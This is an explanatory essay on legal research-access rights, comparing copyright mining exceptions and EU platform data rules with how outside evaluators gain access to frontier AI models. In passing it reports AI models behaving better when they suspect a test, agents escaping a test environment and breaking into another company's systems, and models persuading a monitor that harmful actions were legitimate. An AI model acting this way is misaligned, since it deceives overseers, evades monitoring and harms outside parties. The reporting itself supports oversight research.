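# Lessons from statutory research access rights for giving outsiders access to frontier AI models

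## What is a legal right of research access?

A legal right of research access is a rule that lets researchers use, open or receive something without depending on its owner's goodwill. For example, copyright exceptions let researchers copy works to analyse them by computer, Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give researchers data, and a US exemption lets security researchers break the digital locks on software. People who study the most capable AI models mostly have no comparable right and work with what the companies that built the models choose to allow.

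Suppose a university team wants to find out whether a widely used chatbot deceives its users. The team needs an account that stays open. Anyone who uses a commercial model accepts the developer's terms of service, a contract that includes a usage policy listing forbidden uses. Those uses often include trying to make the model misbehave. A breach of the policy is a breach of the contract, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, so the developer may close the account or go to court.

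The team also needs to run many queries, because a model's answers vary between runs, and a lie that appears once in a thousand conversations will probably not appear in fifty.

An outsider may also need to see inside the model, because recent models can often tell a test from real use and behave better when they suspect a test. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that specialises in detecting deception by AI systems, describes an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The model's written reasoning sometimes included remarks that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers removed those remarks, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An ordinary customer cannot repeat the experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning while the model is working.

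Last, the team must be free to publish what it finds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

### Liberty, immunity and claim

The law could help this team in quite different ways, and the word "right" is used for all of them. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished these senses of the word early in the twentieth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out the scheme that most theorists still use.

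A person has a liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, to do something if she has no duty not to do it. Copyright exceptions for research are liberties that make it lawful to copy and analyse works the researcher can already access. If the chatbot team had a liberty to probe the model for lies, doing so would not be a legal wrong. But the developer could still close the team's account, because a liberty doesn't put anyone else under a duty to make the research possible.

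An immunity, in the everyday sense, shields someone from a particular legal claim. The US exemption protects security researchers from liability under the rule against breaking digital locks, but not from other claims the owner may have, such as breach of contract. (Hohfeld used the term more narrowly, to mean that somebody else lacks the power to change a person's legal position, so in his terms the lock-breaking exemption is closer to a liberty.) A law that barred developers from suing over good-faith tests would give the chatbot team an immunity.

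Only a claim obliges someone else to act, so if the team has a claim to the model's internal data, the developer has a duty to supply the data. Article 40 is the only one of the three laws that creates such a duty, and it needs procedures that a liberty doesn't. Someone has to decide who qualifies, how much they may ask for and what happens when the owner refuses. Under Article 40, a national regulator vets researchers who seek non-public data and then orders the platform to provide the data. In Hohfeld's vocabulary, the regulator holds a power, the ability to place a new duty on the platform, and until the regulator uses it, the researcher can insist on little.

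Most familiar rights combine several of these elements, and the chatbot team would need a combination too. Longpre and colleagues, for example, asked AI companies for two separate commitments. A legal safe harbour would commit companies not to sue researchers who test in good faith, and a technical safe harbour would commit them not to suspend those researchers' accounts. A researcher with only the legal commitment could still lose access if the company suspended their account.

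### What there is to have access to

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Exact definitions vary. Brundage and colleagues include any system no more than a year behind the best, while some laws set a threshold for the computing power used in training. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Alignment research studies whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to make them do so. The chatbot project involves both, because it measures a behaviour, and an explanation of that behaviour could help in training it away.

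"Access" to such a model covers a range of things that differ a good deal in usefulness and in risk.

| Level | What the researcher can see or do | Use in a test for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Send prompts and read the replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Catch lies that are visible in the text |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model rated each possible next word or word-piece | Estimate how often a rare reply would occur without waiting for it |
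| Internal activations | Read the numbers the model computes on the way to a reply | Look for signs that the model represents its own statement as false, or its situation as a test |
| Weights | Examine or change the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model | Retrain a copy to bring out behaviour that safety training has suppressed |
| Training records and company logs | Study the training data, internal test results and records of real use | Trace where a deceptive habit came from and whether real users meet it |

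*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups the technical levels of access into three. Black-box access, the first row of the table, allows plain queries. Grey-box access adds output probabilities, a limited view of activations and the ability to retrain the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to activations and to the signals that drive training. The paper treats information about the model and the time allowed for the work as separate matters. This is sensible, since a team with full access to activations may learn less in three days than a team limited to plain queries would in three months.

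Researchers can have white-box access to a model without receiving a copy of it. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can work on activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or can do the work on the developer's premises. A law that required developers to hand over copies would meet far stronger objections than one that required a secure connection, because anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer.

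The bottom row of the table matters because chatbot conversations, unlike public posts on a social network, are visible only to the user and the company. The university team's own queries show only how the model responds to the team, no matter how many it sends. The team would need the logs of other people's conversations to find out whether the model has misled a patient or an investor.

How far down the table a researcher needs to go depends on what she wants to know. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) have begun to measure this by experiment. For their work on lies, they used four language models whose weights anyone may download, so researchers can look inside them without anyone's permission.

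### Why owners say no

Developers have legitimate reasons for limiting outsiders' access. Goyal and colleagues name trade secrets and the privacy of personal information as the usual grounds. The risk to trade secrets is real, since researchers have worked out features of a model's architecture from its output probabilities alone. If an evaluator learns how to get past a model's safeguards, that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Supervising outsiders also takes skilled staff time, which Charnock and colleagues list as a separate constraint.

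Companies also refuse access for less respectable reasons. According to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), few companies help outside experts to test their systems, "for fear of exposing flaws in their products". An outsider cannot easily tell which motive lies behind a particular refusal, because a company can give the same answer whether it wants to protect a secret or avoid bad publicity.

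The market gives developers some reason to allow outside scrutiny, since those that welcome it get free help in finding faults and a reputation for candour. Several frontier developers have voluntarily let outside organisations test models before release, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that such assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a company may lack the data or the expertise. But these are tests a company wants done. Developers have less reason to allow the deception study, because its benefits would go largely to users and the public, who do not pay for it, while a bad result would harm the developer that gave access and perhaps not a rival that refused it. Buyers cannot correct this imbalance by choosing the more honest product if they cannot tell which one it is.

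Relying on companies' goodwill has had mixed results too. In July 2023 leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their systems. More than a year later Stanford HAI judged the follow-through uneven, and found that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection for independent research. Companies have since become more willing, and by September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies were calling for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. But the access a company grants under pressure can still be narrow. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the inquiry covered seven questions agreed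 in advance, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could strike any non-public information from the report. A university team with only a hypothesis has much less leverage than investigators had after such a serious and public incident.

### Researchers, auditors and government evaluators

Much of the argument about outside access to AI models concerns auditors, but what serves auditors does not necessarily serve research. A researcher, as used here, chooses her own question. She may study something that no company has made a claim about and no regulator has thought of, and she answers to other researchers for her methods. Without needing a commission from the developer, independent researchers found that safeguards could fail when users wrote in languages with little training data, and that customers could remove a model's safety training through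 the developer's own retraining service.

An auditor starts from a claim or a standard and checks whether the company meets it. As Brundage and colleagues define it, a frontier AI auditor is an outsider who rigorously checks what developers claim about safety and security, and judges how well their models and working methods meet the standards that apply. Auditors need deep access to confidential material and normally work under contract with the company they examine, which is why so much of the discussion is about independence. More than a hundred signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want evaluators who work inside AI companies to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. These embedded evaluators may have more freedom than a conventional auditor to follow a lead, but the company still decides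 whom to let in.

Government evaluators include Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They can handle classified information and negotiate with a government's backing, but they also answer to ministers and may have to withhold their results. Official status does not guarantee them good access. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, lists the American centre with private evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR among those that lack the time and model access for rigorous tests.

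The same people may fill more than one of these roles in a single year. The law still has to distinguish between the roles, because a statute that requires every developer to hire an auditor could leave the university team with no more access than it had before.

### Usable and durable

A right of research access can exist on paper and do very little. One test is therefore whether it is usable, meaning that ordinary qualified researchers can get results from it in time. A scheme fails this test if it works only for people with friends at the company, a complaint that Longpre and colleagues heard about developers' access programmes. Getting results in time is hard in this field because developers replace their models often, and a finding about a withdrawn model protects few users.

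The obstacles to using access often lie outside the text of the rule. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to frontier AI or to the computing power for it. Nine stated who could apply. Six did not state how long the access would last, and eight or nine, depending on how one reads the terms, gave no clear path from winning an award to using it as intended. Lavinda had won one such award, a workspace with 25 seats, and asked the university's technology office for the clearance that its policy required. Eighteen days later, Lavinda had received an automated ticket but no answer. One request at one university cannot show how common the problem is, but it does show that a developer may count access as given before any research has begun.

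Statutory rights can stall in similar ways. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that platforms have delayed or refused researchers' requests for public data under the Digital Services Act. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) also describes a funding problem. Researchers cannot win grants without data, but they need grants to afford the long process of applying for data.

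A right is durable if it survives a change of owner, of company policy or of government. Permission written into terms of service is not very durable, because the company can rewrite the terms, and *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) observes that they typically grow stricter over time. A developer's promise to researchers also offers little protection when the government decides who gets access. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

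If the law gives researchers a liberty but lets owners remove it by contract, an owner can end that liberty by revising its standard terms. Some laws therefore include a contract override, a rule that makes a term unenforceable where it forbids what the law permits. The researcher then has an immunity in Hohfeld's strict sense, because the owner lacks the power to change the researcher's legal position. This immunity holds only against the owner. A legislature can still repeal the law, and a temporary exemption lapses unless officials renew it.

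## On what terms do outsiders study frontier models now?

At the end of 2026, outsiders study frontier models either as customers or at the developer's invitation. Customers accept standard terms of service, while invited outsiders negotiate a contract that usually gives them much deeper access.

### Ordinary accounts

Most academics study frontier models as customers, under the companies' terms of service. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* compares the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. The companies wrote most of the restrictions to prevent misuse, but several also apply to legitimate research.

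| Restricted use | Whose terms | Research it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Platform abuse, which often includes getting round a model's safeguards | All five | Tests of how easily users can make a model misbehave |
| National security or intelligence work without the company's approval | OpenAI | Studies of online warning signs of terrorism |
| Inferring people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Anthropic; OpenAI for workplaces and education | Work on sentiment, loneliness or happiness |
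| Classifying people by their behaviour or personal traits | OpenAI | Social science that links online behaviour to personality |
| Impersonating people, including passing a chatbot off as human | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek | Psychology experiments that compare people with models |

Whether a project is allowed often depends on how a company interprets its own terms, which researchers have to guess. OpenAI, for example, permits national security work that it has reviewed and approved, but the Bath researchers found no direct way to request a review. A project that compares five models has to satisfy five sets of terms, any of which may change after a funder has paid for a particular result. The Bath researchers propose a standard "research use" addendum, modelled on academic licences for software and datasets, that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. Their study shows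 what companies could forbid, but not how often researchers give up a project as a result, because it relied on the documents alone and included no interviews with people whose projects had suffered.

A developer that objects to a project can usually close the researcher's account instead of going to court. Misuse filters cannot easily tell researchers from attackers, since both may send the same prompts. A researcher suspended mid-study cannot repeat earlier tests or check a surprising answer. The artist Reid Southen lost access this way while testing whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from films. The threat of suspension also affects researchers who never lose an account. A doctoral student whose whole thesis depends on one company's model has good reason to choose a safer question, and nobody can count the studies that researchers avoid for this reason.

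In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in response to these risks. They asked companies to promise not to sue over research that followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws, and not to be the sole judges of whether it was done in good faith. To prevent unfair suspensions, they suggested that developers let a trusted outside body, such as a university, vouch for researchers. Companies unwilling to do that could at least explain suspensions and hear appeals. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

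Companies have since taken up parts of the legal safe harbour. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended an existing promise to security researchers to cover academic work on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised, to take no legal action over it and to make limited exceptions to their terms of service. These promises bind only the companies that make them. American researchers have little else to rely on, since US officials rejected a petition to extend the lock-breaking exemption to AI research.

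### From pledge to contract

In September 2026 several developers promised to admit embedded evaluators, with access approaching an employee's. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged more loosely to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

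The AI Evaluator Forum set out its minimum conditions on 18 September. Besides editorial control and pay that doesn't depend on findings, its signatories asked for the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including one-to-one conversations with staff. They also wanted evaluators to be able to contact a company's board directly, protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They accepted redactions, but only within a time limit and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. They said embedded evaluation should complement, not replace, broader access for independent researchers.

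On the same day, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying for the work, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The Forum's conditions allow payment that does not depend on the findings but exclude evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Accenture earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI, so outsiders would need to know how much of that work involves Anthropic's models.

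In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both companies insisted on strict control until at least 5 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed three days later.

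Anthropic replied that this account was not true of all its dealings with evaluators. It said that those it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. Second-hand accounts conflict about the contracts that Reuters saw. Stan describes one that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes contracts that forbid it.

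On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research non-profit) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of models).

Anthropic came close to its pledge on the scope of access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk-assessment team has, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic withholds customers' data and legally privileged material. It also withholds its models' architecture unless someone specifically approves an exception, because evaluators work with its rivals too and Anthropic considers architecture seldom relevant to risk.

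OpenAI's agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. On a page that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). Apollo Research is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to work covertly against their developers. METR can set its own priorities, but at first only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for what it does.

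Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners and welcomes OpenAI's voluntary work, but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. Former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which may well be true, since the accord calls for much less than employee-level access.

The contracts also allow more control over publication than the September language suggested. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can remove information in agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on which information belongs in them. METR may then state publicly what access it really had and whether it considers the removals justified. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need the company's approval before they publish.

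OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had skipped a safety check, Apollo would have to find other evidence or ask OpenAI to formally confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

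Some redaction is probably unavoidable. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. The Forum also accepts redactions for intellectual property. The important question in borderline cases is who decides what to redact, and Anthropic's terms give that decision to Anthropic.

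The developers also choose the evaluators. The Forum wanted several organisations with different expertise, and OpenAI's four partners partly meet that aim. Goodfire's position is unusual, though. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz likens the arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. METR has agreements with both developers and experience that few organisations can match, but an evaluator that relies on invitations also has a lot to lose if they stop. The university team studying chatbot lies cannot require either company even to consider giving it access.

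### Consent in practice

The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face's systems shows what a developer may agree to under heavy pressure. According to Radar Digital, the investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, and received more than a thousand logs of what the agents had done. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, with seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model. OpenAI could redact their report, and they changed its structure, emphasis and tone after the company commented on it.

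They nevertheless stated that, apart from exclusions they identified, the report left out nothing relevant to their conclusions, and they praised the access they had received. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not dictate the findings, but weaker evidence that the investigation covered everything important, because the parties had settled the questions before the investigators saw the logs. The incident also prompted Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of Britain's House of Commons, to write to the government asking whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

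A developer can also decline to take part. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had chosen not to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. The report gives no reason for the decision and includes no reply from Anthropic about it. According to the same report, Anthropic had just promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, so it was not refusing all outside scrutiny.

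By December both sides described their relations as good. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament on 3 December that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Anthropic wrote to MPs the next day that it greatly valued its work with the institute. Neither statement mentions the model that Anthropic reportedly held back in September, and Elmore did not claim that the institute tests every frontier model.

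METR's work at Anthropic is a harder test of the voluntary system because the developer cooperated. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote a full internal report on the risks from its models and a public version with some material removed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the part about models that act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new terms, and they based their review solely on the internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

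The review, published on 20 October, was still critical. The METR team agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in mid-July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that its methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. They also found fault with a test that Anthropic had used to judge whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. The test missed some tactics that appeared in later incidents, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate.

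According to 春夏冬, the material missing from the public version included examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how the monitoring systems had responded. After reading these examples, the METR team rated two ways a model might sabotage safety research as riskier, and the monitoring as weaker, than the public evidence suggested. The team recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items.

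Two weeks later METR published a study based on much deeper access, though it could disclose much less to the public. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

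METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. It could redact anything non-public for this study, whereas the terms it had announced in October limited redactions to agreed categories. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

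The redactions soon led to a dispute with Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full study on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), in a reply of the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December, and argued that commercial sensitivity justified withholding material from the public but not from a committee that could read it in confidence. Like the committee, other researchers can read METR's conclusions but cannot rework the analysis or look for a different explanation of the evidence.

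### The case for voluntary access

The voluntary system has produced results quickly. METR's team had begun work inside Anthropic by the month after Amodei's pledge, and OpenAI signed its four agreements about two months after Altman's. A legislature would probably have needed longer just to agree on definitions. Earlier in the year, four competing developers let METR assess the risks from AI agents that they used internally, where no customer could have observed them. The assessment ran for a month, from mid-February to mid-March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

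Cooperation can also give evaluators information that would be hard to obtain by compulsion. Even if a law requires a company to produce a document, it cannot easily make an engineer volunteer that the document leaves something out. For a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. When SecureBio, which researches biological threats, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, then answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to 春夏冬. Anthropic now encourages its staff to talk to METR's embedded team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

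Voluntary terms are also easy to revise, which is useful while nobody knows exactly what embedded evaluators need to see. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review but gave it up for the embedded team, and it may offer SecureBio wider access once the current review is over. It can also test safeguards against leaks with a small group before admitting more people. If a statute had fixed the list of required information in 2024, that list might already be out of date.

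These advantages have gone mainly to a few specialist evaluators, working on subjects the developers agreed to open up. The same flexibility let OpenAI offer less than Altman had promised and let Anthropic pass over a government institute. A legal minimum would still allow developers to offer more, but it could make some of them more guarded. A company that now shares material informally might tell its staff to hand over only what the statute requires.

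## What do copyright exceptions for research allow?

Researchers who analyse published text by computer have long similarly depended on copyright owners' consent. A university that paid for a journal could still need the publisher's permission before its staff ran a program over the articles. Several countries have since changed their copyright laws so that researchers do not need this permission.

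Researchers may need permission to mine texts because mining usually involves copying them. Copyright does not protect facts, so a scientist may read a thousand papers and count how many report a particular side effect. A program doing the same usually downloads the papers, converts them to a uniform format and stores the result, and each step can copy a protected work. In the EU, the maker of a database may also have a separate right to stop others extracting its contents. Mining needs no permission if it makes no copies, or only fleeting ones covered by an older exception. But a team that wants others to check its results generally has to keep the texts it analysed.

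### The EU's two exceptions

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) requires EU member states to allow text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns and other information. It contains two copyright exceptions for this, a strong one for research and a weaker one for everybody.

Article 3, the research exception, covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions such as libraries, museums and archives. A research organisation is a university, institute or other body whose main goal is research, or teaching that includes research. It must either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. The Digital Services Act borrows this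 definition. A university that works with a company keeps the exception and may use the company's mining tools, but a freelance researcher with no institution cannot rely on Article 3.

These bodies may copy works they can lawfully access, and extract material from databases, to mine them for scientific research. Lawful access can come from a subscription or an open-access licence, and covers anything freely available online. The researchers may keep their copies for research, including to let others verify the results, but must store them securely. Owners receive no compensation because the European Parliament and Council expected them to suffer minimal harm.

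Copyright owners may still protect the networks and databases that hold their works. Heavy downloading can strain a server, so a publisher may, for example, check users' IP addresses or require them to log in. These measures must not go beyond what security requires.

Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, mine works for any purpose if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Copyright owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights. For works on the public web, this means using something like a machine-readable notice. An opt-out has no effect on a university that relies on Article 3.

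Article 7 adds a contract override, but only for the research exception. If a publisher's standard licence forbids automated analysis, the publisher cannot enforce that term against a university that mines the articles for research, but can enforce it against a start-up. The override also stops publishers from using the requirement of lawful access to defeat the research exception. Without it, a publisher could sell subscriptions "for reading only" and argue that anyone who mined the articles lacked lawful access for that purpose. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* confirms that the requirement does not let owners rule out research mining in this way.

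The research exception in Article 3 does not mention the rights in computer programs, which Article 4 expressly covers. On that wording, a university that wants to mine a large collection of programs has to rely on Article 4, which lets the owners opt out.

Digital locks are harder to deal with than contracts because a lock works even if it has no legal backing. The directive keeps the legal protection of locks, so it does not let researchers break them, and it expects owners to provide access voluntarily. If they don't, the member state must take "appropriate measures" to let researchers benefit from the exception, even for works supplied on demand over the internet. This duty is the closest the directive comes to giving researchers a claim, since it requires someone else to act. But researchers cannot use it until a national authority or court acts, and the directive leaves the procedure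 to each country.

### A laboratory with a subscription

Suppose a university laboratory in the EU wants to search 200,000 journal articles for unreported side effects of common drugs. The university subscribes to the journals, but its licence forbids text mining, and the publisher's server cuts off any account that downloads more than 100 articles a day.

The laboratory can disregard the ban because Article 7 makes it unenforceable where Article 3 applies. Article 3 applies here because the laboratory belongs to a research organisation, its staff have lawful access through the subscription, and the purpose is scientific research. The publisher cannot demand an extra fee for the right to mine. The laboratory may also keep the articles on a secure server after it publishes, in case another scientist questions the result.

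The download limit is a bigger problem. At 100 articles a day, the laboratory would need about five and a half years to collect its texts, compared with 20 days at 10,000 a day. The directive lets the publisher limit downloads only as far as necessary to protect its server, but it gives no figure. To show that the limit is too strict, the laboratory would need to know how much traffic the server can handle, and the publisher holds that information. The directive asks member states to encourage the two sides to agree on good practice, which could lead to a solution such as a bulk file or a separate connection for mining. If the publisher refuses, the laboratory can seek help from the authorities or the courts, but a three-year grant may run out before it gets an answer.

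The laboratory also depends on the university's subscription. If the publisher raises the price beyond the university's budget, the laboratory can keep mining the copies it has but has no right to next year's articles. Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining*, argues that the lawful access condition can complicate the use of Article 3 or even make it inoperable. This is plausible when a project needs journals from twenty publishers but the university subscribes to only twelve.

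### Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United States

The same laboratory would have a different set of rights elsewhere. The table compares the main rules on four points.

| Rule | Who may rely on it | For what purpose | Can a contract exclude it? | Can a digital lock defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Scientific research | No | Yes, until the owner or the state provides a way through |
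| EU, Article 4 | Anyone with lawful access | Any | Yes, the owner may opt out | Yes, with the same remedy if the owner has not opted out |
| UK, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access | Non-commercial research | No | Yes, but the user can complain to the government |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone | Any, except enjoyment of the work | Unsettled | Possibly |
| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone with lawful access | Computational data analysis, commercial or not | No, but the boundary is unclear | Yes |
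| US, fair use | Anyone | Any, judged case by case | Often | Yes, unless a temporary exemption applies |

Parliament added Britain's rule, *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 29A* (1988), in 2014. Whether it applies depends on the purpose of the research, not the researcher's employer, so an independent scholar can use it but a university team developing a product for a company cannot. The University of Sheffield's staff guide, *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, warns that the exception excludes even indirectly profit-making purposes. That could be a problem for the drug laboratory if a manufacturer were paying for the study.

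The British exception also restricts sharing. Researchers may publish their findings and their own code, but they infringe copyright if they pass the copied articles to anyone else without the owner's permission. Another team checking the drug study would have to get its own access and assemble the collection again. Singapore allows researchers to share copies to verify results or for joint research, which is much more useful for science.

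Japan has gone furthest in loosening restrictions on the use of copyrighted works. Its legislature adopted Article 30-4 in 2018, and it took effect the next year. As translated in Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970), the article lets people use a work "in any way" and to the extent necessary, if they do not aim to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to help others enjoy them. Using a program to count the adjectives in a novel, for example, would meet that condition. The rule also covers commercial mining, according to *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes*.

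The Japanese exception has two important limits. The use must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, and most Japanese practitioners think the exception does not apply if the user has a second purpose that involves enjoyment. Oh-Ebashi (2024), a Japanese law firm, gives the example of training an image generator on pictures of Mickey Mouse so that it will produce more. This training analyses data, but it is also meant to let people enjoy the character.

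Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 is nearly as broad in purpose but has more conditions. LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis* reproduces section 244, under which a user needs lawful access to the original and may use the copy only for the analysis. The section doesn't distinguish between commercial and non-commercial users, and the government has confirmed that it covers both and that companies may use it to train generative AI.

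In the United States, the laboratory would rely on fair use, a general defence to copyright infringement. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the work. This test is flexible enough to cover techniques that no legislature foresaw, but the user may not know whether a use is fair until a court decides. A system's design can affect the result. In *Kadrey v Meta*, a case about training AI on books, Meta had taken steps that kept its model from reproducing more than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the claimants' books. This contributed to the court's finding of fair use, according to the Ministry of Law and IPOS's *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (2026).

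### Contracts and locks

The laboratory's American counterpart is in a weak position without a contract override. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, but not by itself to breach of contract. If the licence forbids mining, the publisher may be able to cancel the university's access or sue, even though the copying would otherwise be lawful.

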